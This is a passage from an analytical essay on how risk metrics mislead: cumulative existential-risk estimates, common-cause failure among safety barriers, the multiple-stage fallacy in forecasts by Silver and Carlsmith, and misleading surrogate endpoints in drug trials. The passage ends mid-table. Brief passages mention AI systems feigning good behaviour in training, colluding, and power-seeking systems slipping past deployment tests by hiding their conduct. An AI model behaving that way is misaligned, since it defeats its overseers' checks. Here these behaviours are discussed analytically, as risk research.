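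Small risks also compound over long periods. Ord uses this to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and a species facing a 1% risk of extinction in each of them would have had roughly a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting so long. The natural risk per century is therefore probably much lower than 1%. The argument covers only causes that have not grown more dangerous over time, so it does not apply to weapons.

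### Thorstad's argument

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that confusing the two kinds of risk can change a conclusion by many orders of magnitude. It criticizes, among others, a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be about 10 million billion future lives. Bostrom infers that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

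Thorstad accepts the multiplication but thinks the word "reducing" obscures how large a change the calculation requires. The calculation works only if the risk being reduced is the cumulative risk over ten million centuries, or a billion years. Many of the researchers he is answering put this century's risk at 15–20%. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving a billion years would be effectively zero. To raise that chance to even 1 in 100 million, people would have to bring the risk down to about two in a million per century and keep it there. The apparently tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires cutting every century's risk about 100,000-fold, and people alive today have little influence over most of those centuries.

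He makes a related point about background risk, the risk from every chain other than the one being reduced. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in a much-cited 2017 paper on biosecurity, had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%. On the most favourable of their three models, the cost came to between $0.125 and $5 per year of human life saved. Their calculation assumed that people who avoided the biological catastrophe would go on to enjoy a million years of future. Thorstad recalculated it with a total existential risk of 20% per century, which cuts most of those futures short:

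| Assumption | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| No background risk | $0.125 to $5 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, cut in biological risk permanent | $50 to $200 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, cut lasts one century | $250 to $1,000 |

At the top of the model's range, biological extinction has a 2% chance per century, so cutting that risk by 1% lowers the total risk from 20% to 19.98%. Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. In the last row, the biosecurity programme no longer costs less per life-year than those charities.

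### The time of perils

Both arguments depend on how risk changes over the coming centuries. Thorstad's two-in-a-million figure assumes the same risk in every century. Suppose instead that the risk this century is 1 in 6, and that humanity, if it survives, has an even chance of lasting a billion years. Cutting this century's risk by 1 in 100 million then raises the chance of lasting a billion years by 1 in 200 million, which is within a factor of two of Bostrom's figure.

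Researchers call this idea the *time of perils*, a fairly short period of high risk followed by a long one of very low risk. Thorstad examines it in another paper, *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris has summarised. The paper starts from a simple model with a constant risk r per century, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value. The expected number of centuries survived is then (1 − r)/r, which is 4 if r is 20% and 49 if r is 2%. Eliminating this century's risk raises these numbers to 5 and 50. The gain is one century in both cases, so it is no larger when the risk is higher.

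The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. In the table, an intervention removes all of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

| Pattern of risk | Expected centuries before | Expected centuries after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 111 | 139 | 28 |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |

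The same improvement in the metric is worth 200 times as much in the bottom row as in the top row, and we cannot find out which row is true by measuring this century's risk.

Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a time of perils. He finds no convincing, precise version of the claim that wisdom will catch up with technological power. He also argues that settlements on other planets would do little to protect humanity from bioterrorism or misaligned AI. He finds an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more convincing. In this model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, so risk rises and then falls. But the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from new technology, and it assumes that enough spending would control those risks.

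Readers of Harris's summary objected that the paper discusses advanced AI only in a footnote, even though many people believe in the time of perils mainly because they expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer. Another reader replied that Thorstad was right to begin with the arguments most common in the academic literature. The objection has some merit, because refuting three arguments for a hypothesis does not make it improbable if its supporters rely on a fourth.

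Ord makes a different argument, that a period as dangerous as this one cannot last long. At a 1 in 6 risk per century, humanity would have only about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. But as he acknowledges, the period could end in extinction as easily as in safety, so this argument gives no reason to expect safety.

The time of perils hypothesis can matter even to a planner who isn't confident in it. Someone who gives the bottom row of the table a 10% chance and the top row a 90% chance should expect a gain of about 21 centuries from removing this century's risk. Thorstad's objections would bring that gain back to nearly one century only if they made the hypothesis very unlikely, and they seem to show only that it is unproven. One could still reasonably doubt a decision that depends almost entirely on the less likely scenario.

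### Delay and prevention

If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 0.2% per year and an agency eliminates it for one year, the agency has only delayed the catastrophe, raising the expected wait from 500 years to 501. The century's risk still falls slightly because the delay pushes one risky year past the end of the century. An analyst who reports risk over a fixed period will therefore always count some delays as prevention. Over a century, for example, a 20-year delay that moves a disaster from year 90 to year 110 would count as complete success.

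Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will certainly go extinct at some point, if only because the universe will become unable to support life. She concludes that the catastrophe is premature extinction rather than extinction as such. In this sense, preventing extinction means delaying it for a very long time.

Even a short delay has value, because people get to live through the additional years. It has much more value if defences improve in the meantime, but it lowers the total risk only if it slows the danger more than it slows the defences. Suppose the yearly risk of a terrible pandemic is 0.2% for fifty years, until a vaccine ends the danger. The total risk is 9.5%. If the laboratories causing the risk close for a year while the vaccine work continues, only 49 dangerous years remain and the total falls permanently to 9.3%. If the closure also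 delays the vaccine by a year, fifty dangerous years remain and the total is still 9.5%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers the reverse case, in which better research policy speeds up science by a year. Dangerous technologies then arrive sooner, so people spend an extra year in the time of perils, but better science might also make every later year safer. The paper estimates that a year of science typically cuts ordinary mortality risks by about 0.26%. If extinction risk fell by the same proportion, a rough calculation suggests that the time of perils would have to last nearly 400 years for the lower annual risk to offset the extra year.

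High risk can also weaken the motive for prevention. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends an economic model in which people discount the future because they might not live to see it. Extinction risk likewise leads a planner to give less weight to future years, which reduces the incentive to protect them.

### When the remedy carries its own risk

All these calculations assume that the intervention does not affect any other chain, but some interventions create a new one. The best-known example is asteroid deflection. *The Deflection Dilemma*, a 1994 chapter by Carl Sagan, Steven Ostro, Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan, warned that a technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. An attacker would have many asteroids to choose from, because simple geometry implies that for every asteroid that hits the Earth, a few thousand of the same size pass closer than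 the Moon.

Suppose a catastrophic natural impact has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year, and a deflection system would prevent 90% of such impacts. The metric for natural impacts would improve by 90%, but the yearly probability of catastrophe would fall by only 0.9 in a million. If the system adds a yearly chance of catastrophic misuse larger than that, the total risk goes up. This can happen without anyone becoming careless, because the new danger comes from what the system can do.

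Misuse seems unlikely, because redirecting an asteroid would take years of precise work, other governments might notice and push it back, and any state capable of it probably has easier ways to cause destruction. But the benefit of a deflection system is also small. According to Wiblin and colleagues, a supervolcano is about 100 times as likely as all asteroids and comets combined to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century. They add that no known method could deflect an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction, so a deflection system might currently provide no reduction in extinction risk to offset its dangers.

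*Risk-risk analysis* is a method for adding up both sides. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set it out in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), using the term *target risk* for the danger a policy is meant to reduce and *countervailing risk* for any danger it creates or increases:

net change in risk = rise in countervailing risks − fall in target risk

The policy lowers the total only if the result is negative. Both terms must refer to the same period and to catastrophes of similar severity, or the subtraction is meaningless. The EA Forum reference entry *Total existential risk* defends treating all existential catastrophes as about equally bad, except those that create vast suffering, because each is so much worse than a future in which humanity flourishes. It also notes that such a total counts a technology's dangers but not the benefits it might bring.

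Seth Baum applied the method to nuclear explosives in a 2019 paper, *Risk–Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. He found that, given other ways of deflecting asteroids, nuclear explosives might be necessary only for the largest objects and those discovered very late. He could not determine whether keeping explosives for this purpose would make war more or less likely, so he could not say whether the policy would raise or lower the total risk. In the illustration above, a planner would have to know whether the yearly chance of misuse is above or below 0.9 in a million, and nobody can estimate government behaviour that precisely.

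## Stages that fail together

The product formula requires each stage's probability to be conditional on the earlier stages, but people often measure the stages separately. For example, an inspector might test two pumps separately, find that each fails 1% of the time, and multiply to get a 0.01% chance that both fail. If the same causes tend to disable both pumps, that estimate is too low, and improving one pump lowers the risk by less than the halving rule implies.

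### Two barriers and a shared cause

The nuclear industry did much of the early work on common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The simplest method in wide use is the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each barrier's failures, β, comes from causes that disable every barrier in the group, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of two barriers fails with probability q, then

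probability that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide.

If each of two barriers fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each barrier's failures are shared with the other, both fail about 0.108% of the time, nearly eleven times as often, and less than a tenth of those joint failures are coincidental. Even if only one failure in a hundred is shared, both barriers fail together about twice as often as they would if their failures were independent.

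The table shows what several improvements would achieve when β starts at 0.1. The operator tracks only Barrier A's failure rate.

| Improvement | A's failure rate | Both barriers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.108% |
| Halve A's unshared failures | 0.55% | 0.104% |
| Eliminate A's unshared failures | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Halve the shared failures | 0.95% | 0.058% |

Halving A's unshared failures cuts A's failure rate by 45% and the joint failure rate by about 4%. Halving the shared failures cuts A's rate by 5% and the joint rate by 46%. An operator who judged projects by their effect on A's failure rate would fund the first, even though the second prevents far more joint failures.

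The conditional probabilities explain the discrepancy. Barrier B fails 1% of the time overall but 10.8% of the time when A has already failed, and the probability that both fail is A's failure rate multiplied by the second figure. Halving A's unshared failures raises that figure to 18.9%, even though B itself is unchanged, because shared causes now account for a larger share of A's failures.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, uses a similar formula to show that a small common-cause term can dominate the risk when the independent failure probabilities are low. Engineers can shrink that term by giving the barriers different sensors, technologies, signal paths or power sources. Adding another identical barrier reduces the risk only slightly. In the example, a third would lower the chance of total failure from 0.108% to 0.1%,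 compared with a hundredfold reduction if the barriers failed independently.

The model is crude because every shared cause in it disables the whole group, when some causes would disable only two barriers out of three. More elaborate models include separate probabilities for those cases. The value of β is also hard to estimate, since double failures are rare even in a large fleet of plants.

### The flood at Fukushima

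On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started as designed. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the generators. It also flooded the switchboards that distribute the power, so two generators that had stayed dry in another building could not power their reactors. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted over the following days.

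Those two generators were air-cooled, while most of the others relied on seawater pumps. The plant therefore had some diversity in how it cooled its generators, but not in its switchboards. At reactor 6, an air-cooled generator and its switchboard both survived, and operators used that one generator to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe.

Operators regularly start emergency generators to test them. These tests are a good measure of how often a generator fails to start because of a fault of its own, such as a flat battery or a blocked fuel line. Even a long run of successful tests could not have shown how likely seawater was to reach the basement. To include that chance in the joint failure probability, an analyst needs a separate estimate of how often large tsunamis occur and a building plan that shows what they would flood.

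### Shared mistakes

Barriers can have a common cause of failure without sharing any equipment. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that programs written this way failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard parts of the program.

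The same paper describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They generated 48 versions using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial overlap in the failures. A company that has one AI model write software and another check it should therefore not multiply the two error rates, even if the models come from different developers.

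AI developers also rely on multiple barriers to keep their systems safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

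To find out where real techniques lie between these extremes, Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a system learning early in training to feign good behaviour. Three of the techniques fit most easily into current training methods: training a model on human ratings, on another model's ratings, or on a weaker model's guidance. These three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, they all work poorly if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Two techniques that depart further from current methods appear to share fewer of these weaknesses, but they would cost more or produce less capable systems.

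The comparison rests on theoretical judgement rather than records of failures, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It identifies conditions under which a technique might fail but doesn't estimate the probability of failure, so nobody can calculate β from it. Some of the judgements also look inconsistent. Dung and Mai suggest that iterated amplification, a radical technique, may be prone to deception and collusion between AI systems, but their summary table marks it as prone to neither. The overlap among the three conventional techniques is easier to believe, because they share so many components.

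The beta-factor example supports the advice to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even if they are somewhat less reliable. An operator whose only barrier fails 1% of the time could add a second barrier that also fails 1% of the time but shares a tenth of its failures with the first. Both would then fail together 0.108% of the time. If the second barrier were instead fully independent but failed 5% of the time, both would fail together 0.05% of the time. The independent barrier fails five times as often when tested alone, but adding it results in about half as many joint failures.

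### When another barrier adds risk

Shared failures make an extra barrier less useful than it looks. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra barrier can even make a system less safe. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Sagan described three ways this can happen. Additional components can introduce new causes of failure that bring down the whole system, such as a guard who helps thieves. Guards may be less vigilant when they assume a colleague is watching, and managers who feel better protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

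Adding guards can increase the risk of a theft if any of them might be an insider. Suppose each guard independently misses an intruder 10% of the time, and thieves succeed if every guard misses them. Each guard also has a 1 in 500 chance of working for the thieves, and one insider is enough to let them in. The thieves succeed 10.2% of the time with one guard, 1.4% with two, and 0.70% with three, but a fourth guard raises the figure to 0.81%. In drills with honest guards, however, the fourth guard would look like a large improvement, because the share of intruders who get past everyone would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%.

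The fourth guard is worth having if the chance that any one guard is an insider is below about 1 in 1,100. Sagan's argument therefore doesn't show that redundancy usually backfires, and better vetting could make the fourth guard worth having. The earlier reliability theorem, that a better component never makes a coherent system worse, still holds because it applies to improving an existing component, whereas hiring a guard changes the system's structure.

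### Stopping the easy threats

The cases that get past one stage may be more dangerous than those it stops. Suppose 100 outbreaks begin, of which ninety are mild and ten are severe. If nobody stops it early, a mild outbreak has a 1% chance of becoming a global catastrophe and a severe one has a 50% chance. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.9 from the mild outbreaks and 5 from the severe ones, so an average outbreak has a 5.9% chance of becoming one.

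A new surveillance programme then stops 80 outbreaks, all of them mild.

| Outbreaks stopped | Outbreaks left | Expected global catastrophes | Chance that a remaining outbreak becomes global |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.9 | 5.9% |
| 80 mild | 20 | 5.1 | 25.5% |
| 8 severe | 92 | 1.9 | 2.1% |

The number of outbreaks falls by 80%, but the expected number of global catastrophes falls by only 14%. A programme that stopped eight severe outbreaks instead would cut the count by a mere 8% and the expected catastrophes by 68%. (At rates this high, at least one catastrophe is almost certain, so the example counts how many to expect. If every chance of becoming global were a thousand times smaller, nearly the same percentages would apply to the total risk.)

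The general rule is

relative fall in catastrophes = share of threats stopped × (average danger of the stopped threats ÷ average danger of all threats)

For the surveillance programme this is 0.8 × (1% ÷ 5.9%), or about 14%. The number of threats stopped is a fair measure of progress only if the ratio in parentheses is close to one, meaning that the stopped threats are about as dangerous as the rest.

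We often have reason to expect a ratio below one. A security screen that catches careless amateurs may miss professionals, who are more likely to succeed at the next stage. But the ratio can be above one. Large asteroids reflect more light than small ones, so astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre but a much smaller proportion of those around 140 metres wide. The share of all near-Earth asteroids found therefore understates the share of the most dangerous ones found.

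A composition effect can also make the agency responsible for the next stage look less competent. Suppose a response team contains 94.1% of outbreaks before the surveillance programme begins and 74.5% afterwards, although it is still just as good at containing each type of outbreak. The reactor containment in the earlier example also appeared to get worse when better pumps prevented the accidents it would have withstood. To tell whether the team has got worse, its managers would have to compare its earlier and later results separately for mild and severe outbreaks.

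### Uncertainty that stages share

The outbreaks differed from one another, but a single threat can create the same problem if nobody knows which type it is. Suppose a new virus is equally likely to be hard or easy to contain. If it is hard to contain, it has a 90% chance of escaping its first city and, if it escapes, a 90% chance of spreading worldwide. If it is easy to contain, both chances are 10%.

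Each stage has an average probability of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The correct answer is the average of the two products:

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.41

The product rule still works if the second probability is conditional on the virus having passed the first stage. A virus that has escaped its first city is nine times as likely to be the hard type as the easy type, so its chance of spreading worldwide is 82% rather than 50%, and the probability of passing both stages is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The error from multiplying the averages grows with the number of stages. If the chance of passing each of six stages is 90% for the hard type and 10% for the easy type, the right answer is about 27%, while multiplying six averages of 50% gives 1.6%.

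Stages can also vary in opposite directions. For example, a virus that escapes easily might tend to spread poorly afterwards. If one stage has a probability of 90% whenever the other has a probability of 10%, their product is 9%, and multiplying the average probabilities gives too high an answer.

When stages share uncertainty, the same change in a metric can affect the total risk by different amounts, depending on what caused it. Suppose laboratory tests show that the virus has only a 10% chance of escaping its first city, down from an estimate of 50%. It must then be the easy type, so the later chance is also 10% and the total falls from 41% to 1%. Now suppose instead that a quarantine lowers the chance of escape from 50% to 10% whichever type the virus is. The total is then 5%, because the virus may still be the hard type, which would probably keep spreading if it escaped.

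### Silver's forecast for Trump

This kind of uncertainty is central to a long-running dispute about multi-stage estimates. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump later won. *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (Hot Air, 2015) reproduces Silver's explanation that he had given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, from the early free-for-all to the party convention. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

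In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this style of reasoning the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He alleged three errors:

- People multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier stages, or do not revise them enough when imagining that those stages have happened.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages.
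- They avoid extreme probabilities, so that adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Silver's forecast could have been reasonable even though Trump won, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, concedes this but makes a more revealing comparison with prediction markets. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and the markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures implied only a 25% chance of passing the last two.

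A model with shared uncertainty fits both numbers better. Suppose there was a 20% chance in August 2015 that Trump was a very strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was an ordinary one, with a 40% chance at each. His average chance at each stage was 50%, as Silver assumed, but his chance of passing all six was 11%. After he had passed four, his chance of passing the other two was 72%. These inputs are illustrative and benefit from hindsight, but "about 50% at each stage" is compatible with a total seven times Silver's.

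Silver later reached a similar figure. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him saying that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver thought the biggest problem was expressing subjective odds as percentages without a formal model. He had avoided building one because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which left little data.

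Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, also blame dependence between the stages, since the qualities and momentum that win one stage help to win the next. They add that every candidate faced similar stages, so Silver's reasoning would give each of the 17 a chance of about 2%, although one of them had to win. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Silver could consistently have thought that Trump's rivals had better odds. But it does show how sensitive the product is to the probability assigned to each stage. Over six stages, raising that probability from 50% to 62% raises a candidate's overall chance from about 2% to about 6%, which is the average for 17 candidates, and few people could say with confidence which of the two figures is right for a given stage.

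### Carlsmith's six premises

The same charge has been central to the debate over a prominent estimate of risk from AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on those before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works.
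2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

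Carlsmith multiplied rough subjective probabilities for the premises and got about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Six equally likely premises would give about 5% if each had a probability of 61% and about 10% if each had 68%, so small changes to each probability can double the result.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every premise will end up near 1 in 64 with six premises and near 1 in 8 with three. He notes that 5% falls between the two and worries that the number of premises largely determined the estimate.

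The two men's own figures support this only modestly. Carlsmith's report also has a three-premise version, which likewise comes to about 5%. If the number of premises were driving his answer, the shorter version should have produced a higher one, although he may have chosen its probabilities with the first result in mind. Soares's off-the-cuff probabilities come to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, a drop of about a tenth in the direction he had predicted. But on the same three premises, his estimate is about fifteen times Carlsmith's. Most of that gap must come from their beliefs about AI, such as how hard it is to make advanced systems safe and whether an early disaster would lead governments to act.

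Soares has a stronger argument about which outcome an analyst chooses to break into stages. Carlsmith had also restated his case positively, in terms of avoiding catastrophe, but in that version humanity survives if any one of several things goes right. More stages then push the chance of survival up, so the restatement is no check on the original. Soares suggests a survival argument in which several things must all go right: people have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. (He says that these are not his own numbers.)

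Carlsmith replies that this argument depends on whether survival requires all three. Humanity might survive with less time, or with mediocre researchers if the problem is easy. That is a good answer to the example, but the exercise is still useful because the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. A person who gets 5% from one breakdown and 22.5% from the other has made a mistake in at least one of them.

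The two disagree less about correlation than their estimates suggest. Carlsmith agrees that someone who has seen the early premises come true should be more confident in the later ones. He was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may often be worlds in which humanity loses control altogether. He recommends making any common factor a separate premise. In Silver's forecast, that factor would be whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, as in the 11% calculation above. For AI, Carlsmith suggests very rapid progress, general incompetence in society's response, or the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most of these questions. He doubts that all the premises are correlated, since the difficulty of the technical problem seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives.

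### Whether to multiply at all

Yudkowsky advised giving up multi-stage estimates altogether, calling them "a doomed methodology." Another of his examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had used conditional probabilities and saw no other route to revival likely enough to matter. But he accepted that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and then revise one's beliefs as far as one would after actually seeing them.

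Kaufman also reports that businesses often estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the proportion who pass each step, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count the visitors who reach the third step and see how many go on to the fourth, so its step probabilities are conditional from the start and already reflect any dependence between the steps. Carlsmith had to imagine the later stages of a process that has never happened. The success of this method in business therefore supports multiplying conditional probabilities, but it doesn't show that guesses of those probabilities are accurate.

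Guessing the probability of a long chain of events without breaking it into stages can also lead to error. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, which can't be correct. A better response to the multiple-stage fallacy is to multiply the stage probabilities separately for each plausible state of the world and then average the results, as in the virus example.

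The halving rule applies whether the total starts at 5% or 77%, so someone choosing between safety measures has less need to settle the dispute over the level of risk. It is less certain that lowering one premise's probability leaves the others unchanged. For example, a test that stops developers from deploying AI systems that seek power clumsily would reduce the number of dangerous systems in use. But the dangerous systems that passed would tend to be better at hiding what they were doing, so Carlsmith's fifth premise would be more likely to hold for them.

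## Metrics that predict harm but do not prevent it

An indicator can predict harm without measuring any of its causes, so it can improve while the risk stays the same. For example, extra heartbeats may be correlated with sudden death without helping to cause it, in which case a drug that suppresses them may not prevent deaths.

Medicine has the best evidence on this problem because doctors can randomly assign thousands of patients to a treatment and count who dies. Counting deaths is slow and expensive, so they often prefer to measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint. One trial of lung-cancer screening needed more than 50,000 people and seven years to show a 20% fall in deaths from the disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use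 a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have *ventricular premature beats*, extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. By the 1980s, extensive research had shown that survivors with many extra beats were unusually likely to die suddenly from a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. There were two plausible explanations. An extra beat at the wrong moment might set off the fatal rhythm, in which case preventing extra beats would save lives. Or heart muscle damaged by the attack might cause both the extra beats and the fatal rhythm, in which case the beats would be only a warning sign.

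The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats by slowing the electrical signals that spread through the heart. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist, recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for drugs of this kind. Many thought a trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious, but the sceptics got one.

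The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. The researchers first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, including moricizine, and used a portable monitor to check whether the extra beats went away. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, so a drug had already improved the risk metric in every patient being compared.

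The patients on encainide and flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the totals from the final analysis, after an average of ten months. The table also lists the causes of death.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
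| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators had stopped this part of the trial in 1989, after 56 deaths against 22. They concluded that doctors should not give either drug to patients like these, even though both could suppress the extra beats. They did not know whether the result applied to other kinds of patients.

The trial continued with moricizine in patients whose hearts were in worse condition. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators stopped this part early too, because too many patients died of cardiac causes in their first two weeks on the drug and the trial seemed unlikely to show a long-term benefit.

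If damaged muscle caused both the extra beats and the deaths, and the drugs only suppressed the beats, the two groups should have died at the same rate. The excess deaths mean that the drugs also did harm that a count of extra beats could not detect. The final analysis left the mechanism unexplained. Cardiologists have since suggested that when the drugs slow the signals in muscle that is short of blood, an impulse can circle back and restart itself, which would turn a temporary shortage into a fatal arrhythmia.

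Other intermediate metrics would not have revealed the danger either. The two groups differed in deaths, but fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and dangerous but non-fatal rhythms were about equally common in both.

Many patients at risk of sudden death now receive an implanted defibrillator, which detects a lethal rhythm and stops it with a shock. Lauer notes that trials have shown these devices save lives. A defibrillator isn't designed to suppress extra beats, so a doctor who judged treatments by the number of extra beats would have preferred the drugs that suppress them.

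### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year CAST stopped the two drugs, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a test for when a surrogate can stand in for the real outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, where Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and W the treatment,

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

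This means that Y is *conditionally independent* of W given S. If it holds, we can work out a treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. Suppose survivors with frequent extra beats have a 6% risk of dying within a year, while those with few have a 2% risk. Without treatment, 90% of patients have frequent extra beats, so the average risk is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 2%, or 5.6%. If a drug cuts the share with frequent beats to 20% and Prentice's criterion holds, the average risk falls to 2.8%.

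Now suppose the drug also adds four percentage points to everyone's risk by some other route. The average risk on the drug is then 6.8%, which is worse than no treatment. The criterion fails because a patient with few extra beats has a 2% risk off the drug and a 6% risk on it. But patients with frequent extra beats are still four points more likely to die than patients with few, whether or not they take the drug, so checking only whether the metric predicts death would not reveal the problem.

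*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate marker and worsen the outcome, even when the two are perfectly correlated in each group. Suppose a patient's eventual damage is exactly twice the marker in the control group and three times the marker in the treated group. A drug that lowers the average marker from 10 to 8 then raises the average damage from 20 to 24.

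Multipliers can differ when the marker includes both harmless and dangerous cases. Baker and Kramer discuss adenomas, bowel growths of which only some can become cancer. A drug that removed only the harmless ones would lower the adenoma count without preventing any cancers, much as the surveillance programme in the earlier example stopped only mild outbreaks.

A surrogate can also work for one treatment and fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and deaths. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a large randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. Doctors had assumed for years that it protected the heart. Baker and Kramer suggest that the therapy may cause these events by making blood more likely to clot in the coronary arteries. Evidence that a metric is valid for one kind of intervention may therefore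 not extend to an intervention that works differently.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traces it to three possible causes:

- *An opposing direct effect.* The treatment harms patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart drugs apparently did.
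- *Confounding.* Something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as carefulness did in the smoke-alarm example.
- *A failure of transitivity.* The people whose surrogate improves are not the people whose outcome depends on it.

A failure of transitivity is the least intuitive of these because it can happen even when only the surrogate affects the outcome. Suppose a marker has three possible levels and a patient's risk of death depends on nothing else. The table shows 1,000 such patients.

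| Marker level | Yearly risk of death | Patients without the drug | Patients with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0 | 800 |
| 60 | 1% | 900 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 100 | 200 |
| Average marker | – | 64 | 36 |
| Expected deaths | – | 29 | 48 |

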